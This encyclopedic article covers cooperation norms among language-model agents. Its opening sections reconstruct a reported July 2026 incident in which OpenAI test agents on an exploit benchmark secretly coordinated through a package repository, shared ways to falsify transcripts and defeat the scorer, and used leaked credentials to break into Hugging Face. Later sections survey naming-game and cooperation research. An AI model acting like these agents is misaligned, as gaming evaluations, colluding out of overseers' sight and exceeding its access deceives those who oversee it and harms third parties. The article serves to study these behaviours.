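# Cooperation norms among language-model agents that share a workspace

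## The agents, the message board and the events of July 2026

Cooperation norms among language-model agents are the rules of conduct that agents come to expect of one another when many of them can read and write in the same place. The rules cover who does which job, who may change a common file, whose objection stops a plan, whose orders count, and how much one agent owes the rest. Agents can develop these rules without anyone programming them in. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing and meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. Within days they were working under such rules and complaining when others broke them.

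That episode is unusually well documented. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed it from the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. AI assistants did most of the reading. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August 2026. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation and could redact non-public information from it. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims.

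### Agents, instructions, conventions and norms

An agent, in this setting, is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly writing out some reasoning, using a tool (usually a command line) and reading the result. A run is one agent's work on one task, from launch until it submits an answer or is shut down. An agent's budget is the amount of work it may still do before its run ends. In July, some agents had enough budget to continue for days while others had almost none left, and much of what agents asked of each other depended on that difference. Many agents may be copies of one model, but each copy starts its run with no memory of what the others have done, so it can learn about them only from what they leave behind.

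The transcript is the record of a run. For the July agents, it includes their written reasoning as well as their actions. Investigators use that reasoning as evidence when they write that an agent believed or wanted something. After an agent submits its answer, an automatic program called the scorer determines whether it has passed.

An agent may leave a file alone because of an instruction, a convention or a norm. An instruction comes from the people who set the agent's task, and it binds because of who gave it. With a convention, the agents all happen to keep their notes in separate files, and an agent that wrote in the wrong one would only confuse itself and the others. With a norm, the other agents expect the agent to stay away from the file and object if it does not.

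The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). He defines a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation where they want their actions to fit together. Each person conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. A different regularity would have worked as well, such as driving on the left instead of the right. Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), adds the idea that people ought to conform. In her account, people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and think enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with a penalty for those who don't.

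Both kinds of rule appeared in July. The agents began their messages with "zz", which made them easier to find in a long listing. Omitting the letters made a message harder to see but wronged nobody. By contrast, agents that posted HOLD on a shared resource expected the others to leave it alone, and some protested when the others did not.

Instructions are harder to separate from norms than the definitions suggest. A request posted by another agent has no authority from the people who set the task, but Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have taken such requests for instructions. An OpenAI researcher also told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that complied with a stranger's message may therefore have been following a norm, or simply complying with a request as language models tend to do.

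### A benchmark with impossible tasks

The July agents were all working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine that Chromium-based browsers use, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and must find a way to run unauthorized code. As proof, it returns a "flag", a piece of data that only a successful attack can reach.

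As Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark, an agent passes a task only if it captures the flag through the flaw that the task named. Software often has other flaws that are easier to exploit, so a second AI agent reads the transcript and judges which flaw the attack used. In the published tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which the judge accepted 120, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which it accepted 157. Two of the researchers also labelled 58 attacks by hand, and the judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on every one.

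Not every task in the benchmark has a known working attack, and Wang and colleagues list among its limitations that some flaws may not be exploitable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. These targets were included unintentionally, because it is hard to prove that a given flaw cannot be exploited.

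OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever answered correctly over many attempts, and found 198 of 898, or 22%. One would expect this share to be higher than the 30 to 40% described as impossible, because the unsolved tasks should include all the impossible ones and some that are merely hard. A possible explanation, which neither document gives, is that an agent can capture the flag of an "impossible" task through some other flaw, and that OpenAI counts this as a solution.

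Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. The board was therefore used mostly by agents that were stuck, and any norms that developed there did so among agents with no honest way to succeed. It is unclear how far those norms would carry over to agents with work they could finish.

### How the board began

OpenAI traces the agents' habit of leaving messages to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in a shared software repository, a service from which agents install program packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes and add their own. The practice continued into late June, when agents on an ExploitGym evaluation used the repository as an improvised message board. A monitoring alert on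 27 June led OpenAI's responders to that evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took the repository offline. OpenAI replaced it two days later with a fresh copy, which erased every message.

The July board started empty, but the agents that built it had some relevant experience. OpenAI writes that its internal research model had trained while the earlier board existed, and that training had in rare cases rewarded the use of improvised channels. This may partly explain the speed of what followed.

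On 7 July OpenAI restarted the evaluations and began to launch tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets, each in its own isolated environment. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July some of them were exchanging messages through the repository. At about 23:00 an agent that didn't know about those messages opened a second channel, which became the main board. The agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible because the program discarded the flaw's output. It had also noticed that other agents were using the same repository, and in its first message it asked them for ideas.

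Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. "We've found other agents!" one newcomer wrote in its reasoning. PHASEONE10841 seems not to have understood what it had started; its reasoning describes many agents discovering messaging at the same moment. The numbers jumped again on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more batches.

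By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted the traffic using text patterns, so the categories are rough, but the proportions are clear enough. About 37,400 messages shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked a question or made a request, 6,700 reported a result, and 3,800 dealt with coordination itself. The agents also shared more than 5,000 files, cut into pieces small enough to post, and these pieces account for most of the raw entries on the board. Most of the information concerned ways to cheat. Some agents with the same task worked together on an honest solution, although OpenAI had not allowed collaboration either.

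Two models supplied nearly all these agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the later attack on Hugging Face to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The shares on the board as a whole may have been a little different, since a search for transcripts of agents that had used the board returned 1,074 from the internal model and 122, or about 10%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol was running without the filters against cyberattacks that its public version has. Most of the conduct in the July record is therefore that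 of one unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained towards two of the traits seen in the episode.

### The answer that the agents would not use

Within an hour of the board's opening, an agent called c03220 posted a message suggesting that the flags came from a public formula with a default setting, and that any agent could therefore calculate the flag for its own task without attacking anything. Another agent, V8SAME, later captured its flag from the target and found that it matched the calculated one. The agents now had a way to produce the right answer to every task.

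The agents could have submitted the flag, but they held back because of how they expected it to be scored. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and expected the scorer to search their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag and fail any agent that had not obtained it through the intended flaw. They called such a scorer "causal" because it would check how the flag had been obtained. The task instructions supported this expectation by warning each agent that any approach other than using the intended flaw would fail.

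The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag. Such an agent expected to fail whatever it did, because even if it later staged a convincing attack, the transcript would still show that it had seen the flag beforehand. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task.

As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not switched on a judge to read the transcripts, and the agents would have passed if they had simply handed in the calculated flags. This conclusion is based on the investigators' understanding of how OpenAI configured the benchmark; nobody reran the agents to test it. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents' attempts to tamper with their records never altered the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see", which leaves unclear whether any grader was reading the logs of these runs.

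The belief was understandable, since the published description of the benchmark and the agents' instructions both supported it, and the agents could not check OpenAI's settings. But they applied it inconsistently. They worried a great deal about the actions in their transcripts and hardly at all about their written reasoning, where many of them discussed cheating explicitly, although a judge with the full transcript would have seen that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents overlooked this, but suggest that training may have taught them not to expect scorers to look at their reasoning.

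Mistaken or not, the belief did a great deal to turn a help desk into a collective. Without it, an agent with a calculated flag would have had every reason to submit and end its run. With it, agents whose tasks had nothing to do with each other all lacked the same thing, namely a way past the scorer, and a discovery by any one of them would serve the rest. It also created a class of agents that thought they had little left to lose, which made them natural candidates for dangerous experiments. (This is an inference from the record. No experiment has removed the belief and watched what happened.)

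The shared search took shape on 9 July, about ten hours after the board opened, when a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The older agent passed on its notes and explained that the calculated flag was known but unusable. PHASEONE[big], which was itself poisoned, then directed the work of hundreds of agents. Some tried to replace the target programs with versions that really could be broken in the intended way. Others worked on falsifying transcripts or interfering with the grading. Wijk and colleagues believe that these efforts made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began. None had produced a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

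### Hugging Face, and the end of the runs

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a dataset there that looked useful. It contained recorded attempts by another company's model at a closely related benchmark. The owner had restricted access, so the agent asked for help on the board. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working login credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for everyone. Agents spent the rest of the day asking for access to private datasets, and a few got it.

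The intrusion itself began at about 04:40 on 11 July, when 38148c got one of Hugging Face's servers to return private files. Another agent repeated the trick and posted the method. By around noon hundreds of agents were dropping other work to join, and at about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on the company's machines. By then most of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face. About 700 agents eventually took part, for reasons that included hoping for help with their own tasks and wanting to be useful to the others.

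The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes a search for solutions, which is a familiar kind of cheating. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution to steal. The two aims are hard to tell apart because the same private datasets might have held both, and the outside investigators relied on an AI system to sort the agents' reasoning and had little time to check its work. Still, their reading fits better with what the agents believed about the flag, since an agent that can already calculate its answer has little use for another copy. The difference also affects how cooperative the attack was, because a stolen solution helps the agents that share one task, while knowledge of the scorer would have helped them all.

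At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI system had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because so many ended together and they had not seen agents discuss a time when many budgets would run out. The agents were probably cut off before they could submit an answer, so nobody knows whether the cheating would have worked.

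Activity was already low when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Several noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One considered whether it was worth telling the others, decided that they ought to know, and posted on the board that this line of work could no longer continue.

The outside investigation stops at that date, but a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of its practices. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI reports that agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July it linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and in the first hours of that day its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The public learned of the message board only on 5 August, when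 OpenAI described it at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

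## How shared conventions start and spread

Within hours of the July board's opening, agents were labelling their questions, replies and files in ways other agents recognised, although they had no format to start from and no agent in charge. Researchers have deliberately produced this kind of agreement in the naming game, a much simpler setting where they can follow each move.

### The naming game

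In the naming game, the members of a group have to settle on a name for something, and any name would work as well as another. Two members at a time are paired at random, and each proposes a name. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. No member sees the whole group or earns anything extra if the whole group agrees. The standard mathematical version dates from 2006, and human volunteers have since played the game.

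Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the game. Each agent picks a name from a pool, usually of ten letters. If two partners pick the same letter, each gains 100 points; otherwise each loses 50. An agent's prompt lists its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a larger group or that the partner keeps changing.

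The researchers also shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every game. Without shuffling, copies of one model can agree before they have influenced each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a 2026 benchmark, reports naming games in which five models matched in all of the first twenty games, always on the first name in the list. Random choices among ten names would match about one time in ten.

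### Four agents and two names

Suppose four agents choose between Q and M, one of the pairs Ashery and colleagues tested. Agents 1 and 2 meet first and both play Q. Agents 3 and 4 meet and both play M. Each agent has gained 100 points, and the group is evenly split. Then agent 1 meets agent 3, agent 2 meets agent 4, and both pairs fail to match.

After a single game, the agents nearly always repeated their name if the game had succeeded and switched if it had failed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, did so after 99.4% of successes and 97.3% of failures. If agents always followed this rule, the four could never agree. In each failed game, the Q player would switch to M and the M player to Q, so there would always be two of each.

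What makes agreement possible is that agents sometimes stay put after a failure, and Ashery and colleagues measured how often this model does so:

| Agents | First game | Second game | Chance of playing M in the third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | played Q, partner played Q | played Q, partner played M | 93.6% |
| 3 and 4 | played M, partner played M | played M, partner played Q | 15.9% |

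Given these rates, the four agents have about a 65% chance of splitting evenly again on their next play, about a 26% chance of an M majority, and about a 9% chance of a Q majority. An M majority is more likely than a Q majority because M players keep their name after this failure 15.9% of the time, while Q players keep theirs only 6.4% of the time.

Once three agents play M and one plays Q, the Q player fails in every meeting, while each M player fails only when it meets the Q player, which is a third of the time. The agents' memories therefore fill up with successes on M. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of naming games among different models, found that language models tend to play the majority name in their memory, and that larger models do so more strongly. A small lead therefore tends to grow until the other name disappears.

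### Larger groups, and which name wins

Ashery and colleagues ran most of their games with 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models' groups settled on a single letter, three of them by round 15. A round is enough games for each agent to play once or twice on average. Groups of Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter, in about as many rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

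The groups converged on some letters more often than others. This sometimes reflected the preferences of individual agents. When A was in the pool, single agents overwhelmingly picked it in their first game, and the group then converged on it. But groups also developed preferences that single agents lacked. In the ten-letter pool without A, first choices by Llama-2 and Claude showed no significant preference, yet some letters won much more often than others. When there were only two names, single agents of all four models started out close to even, but their groups leaned towards one of the two.

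The stubbornness in the four-agent example is one source of this lean. Another is a preference that appears after agents have tried both names and failed with both. Llama-3.1 agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents without a preference would return to their first name equally often in both cases. The preference does not appear in an agent's first game, when its memory is empty, so anyone who tests agents one at a time, with no history, will miss it.

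In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups of different sizes and found that interaction can strengthen a preference that single agents already have, create a new one, or override the existing one. The effect of group size was nonlinear and differed between models, so a trial with a handful of agents may not reliably predict what a thousand will do. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly an agent's opinion follows the majority's. In three models, including GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups went from 20 agents to 500.

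### How few agents can overturn a convention

After a group had settled on one name, Ashery and colleagues added some agents that always played the other name, known as a committed minority. Every game between a committed agent and an ordinary one fails until the ordinary one switches names. In theoretical models, the committed share needed to flip a whole group ranges from 10 to 40%, and experiments with people support a figure of about 25%.

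For the language models, the share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%. It was lowest in Llama-3 groups of 48, where one agent was enough, and highest in Llama-2 groups of 24, where it took 16 agents, a majority. Much of the difference depended on which name the group already used. Replacing the name that groups of that model tended to favour took a large bloc of committed agents, while a few were enough to replace the other name. Some Llama-3.1 groups dropped the less favoured name without any committed agents.

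These thresholds also depend on the time allowed, since for three of the four models the researchers counted only flips that happened within 30 rounds. In the later benchmark of agent societies, six committed agents in a group of 24, the same 25% share as the human threshold, took over completely after 162 games. A quarter can therefore be enough, but the range from 2 to 67% suggests that language models have no common threshold.

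The convention a group adopts also depends on which models are in it. *Who Is the Influencer?* mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's name took over, even though no name was better than another. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced random meetings with networks in which each agent meets only its neighbours. It reports that the shape of the network affects whether a group agrees and how easily a minority can sway it.

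### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models have read a great deal of social science, perhaps including papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery and colleagues may therefore have watched models repeat a known result. ("Data leakage" means that a model's training data already contained what a test is supposed to find out.)

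Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game, and most said to repeat a successful choice. They did less well at predicting the end, although many got that right too. The game's code also makes agents retain the last name that matched, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the agents go on to use it.

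The original researchers replied in August 2025. On the mechanical complaint, they pointed out that retaining a successful name is a standard part of the game. This rule explains how two agents come to agree, but the puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why groups favour some names over others.

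Flint Ashery and colleagues respond to the leakage concern by noting that all the models they tested, when asked whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, answered one opponent every time. The advice that models had given Barrie and Törnberg, to lock in the first name that works, suits a game against one opponent but would hinder agreement in a group. In the example above, agents 1 and 2 would stick to Q forever, agents 3 and 4 would stick to M, and the group would never agree. The committed minorities also count against leakage, since a model reproducing a remembered outcome would have no reason to abandon a convention once the group had reached it.

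This is fairly strong evidence that the models were not reciting the outcome, but it doesn't show where their habits came from. They could easily have picked up the tendency to repeat what worked, and to switch to a partner's choice of name after a failure, from text about coordination. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that this would not trouble them, because the result for the group still depends on who happens to meet whom. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students are more likely than other people to reach the textbook outcome in such games. Nobody concludes from this that the students are not really coordinating. For predicting what a group of agents will do, knowing that they have these habits matters more than knowing where the habits came from.

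### Message formats on the July board

The first convention was the prefix "zz", which made messages easy to find. The agents' usual listing tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages above millions of unrelated entries. Wijk and colleagues suggest that PHASEONE10841, the agent that opened the board, may have got the idea from a repository called "zzhacked" that it had noticed there.

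During the first evening, agents also settled on ways to name themselves, mark message types and address each other. A typical question began with "zzASK", followed by the recipient's name, the sender's name, what appears to be the time of day, and the problem in words joined by underscores. It ended with the label under which the sender wanted its answer, such as "zzANSWER_V8REG" for an agent called V8REG. V8REG could then search the listing for that label. By 13 July, at least 24,778 messages combined a reply label with the name of a sender or recipient, and the investigators think their strict search missed many more.

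Agents also began sharing files on the morning of 9 July. They converted each file to text and posted it in numbered pieces, and many had scripts to do this and to reassemble the files they received.

Most of these formats never narrowed down to one, unlike the letters in the naming game. Agents labeled replies ANSWER, ANS, REPLY, RESP or R, began questions with ASK, QUERY or Q, and numbered the pieces of a file in many different ways. This is probably because a mismatch did little harm. A language model can interpret "ANS" as easily as "ANSWER", whereas in the naming game each player lost 50 points when their letters differed. The exception was the "zz" prefix, which nearly every agent used. That fits this explanation, since a message without the prefix was likely to go unseen. Wijk and colleagues worked with an OpenAI researcher to look at the entries without "zz" and found nothing that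 looked like deliberate communication.

New agents also learned the formats differently from players of the naming game, who see only their own last few games. A newcomer to the board could read what hundreds of earlier agents had posted, and newcomers began posting in the same style almost at once, without having to fail first.

### The mailbox, invented twice

By the evening of 9 July, the board's list of top-level entries had grown to 14 megabytes, and an agent had to get through it to find its replies. Better labels could not solve this problem. At 21:13 UTC, an agent called AIC71C created a directory named "zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET". It posted a notice asking an agent it was working with to leave a result inside, citing the size of the list, but no agent ever put a message there.

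About five hours later, agent 23619E had the same problem and thought of the same solution. It considered in its reasoning whether to introduce a new convention, which suggests that it did not know of the earlier attempt, and Wijk and colleagues treat this as a separate invention. The agent created "zzINBOX23619E" and told the others how to use it. Within minutes it tried to leave a message in the inbox of another agent, 23619B, which appears to have had the same task. No such inbox existed so soon after the announcement, and 23619E went back to posting on the main list.

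After another five hours, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. By 11 July that inbox held 12 entries, and 23619B had created its own inbox under the name 23619E had guessed.

About eight hours after 23619E made its inbox, a new one called "zzINBOX_H3BLOSC" appeared on the board. Seven minutes later, another agent looked inside it and made "zzINBOX_CURR25167X", which eventually collected 124 entries. This was the first agent that demonstrably copied the idea from another. It noted in its reasoning that it would use the new convention because its own inbox would be shorter than the main list.

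Wijk and colleagues count 19,504 messages that used mailboxes up to 13 July. The count is imprecise because their search patterns also matched chats, threads and other channels. Even so, mailbox directories had gone from an empty mailbox to a normal part of the board in about four days.

It is unclear why the first mailbox failed and the second caught on. AIC71C had asked one agent for a specific result, whereas 23619E gave everyone general instructions and had a partner that eventually used them. That may explain the different outcomes, or the list may have become more of a nuisance by the second attempt.

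Another practice on the board suggests that instructions matter. At least three agents appear to have found a way to falsify entries in their own transcripts before the agent whose method became popular. One of the three stopped running 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed its own system. Neither of the other two seems to have posted code that others could easily run, while the later agent posted a ready-made package. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had used such a technique. (The times are reconstructions, so the order could be wrong.)

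### Copying and parallel invention

An agent copies a practice if it adopts the practice because it has seen another agent use it. In parallel invention, two agents arrive at the same practice independently. Among people, a shared odd detail is usually good evidence of copying, because two strangers are unlikely to choose it independently. If one person in ten would choose a certain name unprompted, a second person is ten times as likely to use that name if they copy the first person as if they choose for themselves.

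When agents are instances of one model, a matching name may be no evidence of contact between them. If every copy would pick the first name in a list, as five models did in the benchmark, a match is just as likely without contact as with it. Most of the July agents were copies of one model, with similar tasks and the same overlong list to read. "Inbox" is also the obvious English word for what they were naming. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too cryptic to make sense on their own, which is another sign of how much the agents had in common.

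The transcript for "zzINBOX_CURR25167X" shows the agent opening another agent's inbox, remarking on the convention and then making its own inbox. Few cases can be traced this completely, because an agent could have scrolled past an example without reacting to it or picked up the idea without mentioning it in its reasoning, and most of the transcripts have small gaps. It is unclear from the record, for example, whether "zzINBOX_H3BLOSC" was a copy of 23619E's idea or a third invention.

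A better test would be to give fresh agents the same tasks and an overcrowded board with no mailboxes, then count how many made a mailbox. If nearly all did, copying would not be needed to explain the spread of mailboxes in July. The outside investigators could not try this with the internal model that most of the agents ran on, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

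Deleting old messages might stop a practice that agents copy from one another, but it would do little to stop one that each new agent can think of independently or has learned in training. OpenAI came close to testing this, without intending to, when it erased the earlier board. Two days later, agents separately set up two new ones.

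## Trades, gifts and help without return

Unlike copying a message format, helping another agent uses some of the helper's own budget, so the helper might want something back. A few agents on the July board did ask for something. In one exchange that Wijk and colleagues quote, two agents each needed a modified file to stay unaltered in a shared store, even if the agent crashed or its run ended. One asked the other to keep checking its file and replace it if it vanished or changed, and offered to do the same in return. The other answered that it was already doing its half.

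Bargains like this were a very small part of the board's activity. Agents usually gave away what they had found, and often their labour too, with no clear benefit to their own tasks.

### When it pays to return a favour

In direct reciprocity, one party helps another because the other has helped it before or may help it later. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) points out that this requires repeated meetings and some memory of them. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from third parties, who help an agent when it needs something because they have seen or heard that it helps others.

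*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets out the simplest model, the repeated donation game. In each round, two players simultaneously decide whether to help each other. A player who helps loses *c* and gives the other a larger benefit *b*, so if both help, each gains *b* − *c*. In a single round, each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

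Repetition can change this. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that the same two players meet again, so that they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds in total. Suppose one of them helps until its partner refuses, and never helps again after that. A partner that always helps can expect to gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) over the whole game. A partner that refuses from the start gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore better if

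(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

Direct reciprocity requires the chance of meeting again to exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain, a condition associated with the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 5, the chance must exceed 0.2.

| Chance of meeting again | Expected gain from always helping | Expected gain from always refusing |
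|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 |

In indirect reciprocity, the chance that others know how a player has behaved replaces the chance of meeting again. In *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, Ito and Tanimoto (2020) recalculated the payoffs and found them to be the same in both cases.

Short runs weaken direct reciprocity because both agents have to be running when the favour is returned. If an agent expects only a 5% chance of that, reciprocity favours helping only when the recipient gains at least 20 times what the helper gives up. An agent about to submit its answer has no future meetings, so reciprocity gives it no reason to help, however large the benefit.

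Some pairs on the board had time to keep track of what they owed each other. Agents with large budgets ran for days, and Wijk and colleagues found that a name on the board usually belonged to the same agent throughout. Language models can also reciprocate in repeated games. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models against 240 established strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same basic conflict as the donation game. The models tended to cooperate, to respond when the other player defected, and to be forgiving. So the shortage of trades in July probably doesn't mean that agents of this kind can't trade.

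The bargain over the two files is a strange case for the theory. Each agent wanted protection in case its own run ended, but an agent whose run has ended can't retaliate, so the survivor would then have had no reciprocal reason to keep its promise. The bargain may have been workable anyway because the checks ran as automatic background processes that would continue unless somebody stopped them.

### Giving away what one has found

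The condition is much easier to meet when the helper gives up little. An agent that has found a useful technique can describe it in a short message and go on using it. If the sender loses 0.01 by writing the message and the reader gains 5, the chance of meeting again need only exceed 0.002. If the sender loses nothing, there is no threshold. One message can also help hundreds of readers, and the agents weren't competing for a limited number of passes. Under those conditions, even a slight inclination to help would make an agent share.

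Some agents gave reasons anyway. One thought it might be unfair to withhold a flaw it had found, because the others had their own tasks and deadlines. It also noted that its instructions did not ask the agents to help each other and that the board was risky.

In the best-documented gift, PHASEONE10841, which had opened the board, handed its notes to a newcomer, PHASEONE[big], on 9 July. The newcomer's request had promised credit and collaboration in return, but PHASEONE10841 does not mention the credit in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote. It notes that the newcomer has the same task and enough budget to take over the research, and decides to send everything in compressed form. The notes immediately saved the newcomer some work by showing that someone had already inspected one piece of source code. The newcomer decided to thank PHASEONE10841 and coordinate with it.

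PHASEONE10841 did get something back after giving its notes away, though there is no sign that it had expected to. Its run lasted long enough for it to test a method of falsifying tool results posted by another agent. The method came from a line of work that PHASEONE10841's successor had helped to start. Other agents also passed on what they knew as their runs were ending, when they could expect the least in return.

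### Who does the work

Posting a finished discovery takes little effort, which explains why an agent would share one. This explains less well why an agent would spend hours making a discovery that others could have made instead. If hundreds of agents need the same way past the scorer, each could wait for another to find it. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' work without contributing.

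Wijk and colleagues describe two ways agents might have free-ridden on the board. An agent could have worked only on its own task while urging the others to do the generally useful work, or it could have tried to get agents with other tasks to work on its task. The researchers noticed neither. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction worked only on those tasks, but newcomers often joined an existing project without much thought about what they would gain from it.

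This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The investigators had an AI system search all of the transcripts for agents helping others, but they list no searches for free-riding. The simplest free-rider would read the board and never post, and the investigators don't report how many agents did that.

The work was also cheaper for these agents than it would be for a person with other things to do. Most of them had tasks that no model had ever solved, and a budget earned nothing if it went unspent. An agent that has given up on its own task loses little by working on somebody else's. (The exceptions are the experiments that put the helper's own task at risk, where the cost could be everything the agent had left.)

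### Public goods games

Researchers study free-riding with public goods games, in which each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played for 15 rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among all seven agents, regardless of how much each had contributed.

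Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if all seven give everything, and with 20 if none of them gives anything. If one agent gives nothing while the other six give everything, it ends with 47.4 tokens and the others with 27.4 each. An agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in, so it always gains by giving less.

In every round, the agents could also choose between two groups with separate pots. Members of one group got another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

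| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. As a group they contributed less than the other models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not automatically improve cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in groups of four that mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents for ten rounds. Cooperation declined steadily as the share of o1 agents rose, and the o1 agents also reduced the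 contributions of the GPT-4o agents in their groups.

It is less clear that the reasoning itself is the cause. The three o3-mini rows are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. As reasoning increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, while free-riding first fell to zero and then jumped to 29.5%. The difference between the o1 models and the others could come from something else in how OpenAI trained them. The July agents also reasoned at length, and much of their reasoning was about how to help one another.

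Unlike agents on the board, agents in the game couldn't talk, and they got new random labels in every round, so nobody could repay a particular helper or build up a reputation. They could single out a selfish player only by punishing it in the same round, but three of the four non-reasoning models used rewards almost exclusively. DeepSeek-V3 gave one punishment for every 20 rewards and GPT-4o-mini one for every two, while people in the 2006 experiment the game is based on punished more often than they rewarded.

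### Copies of one model

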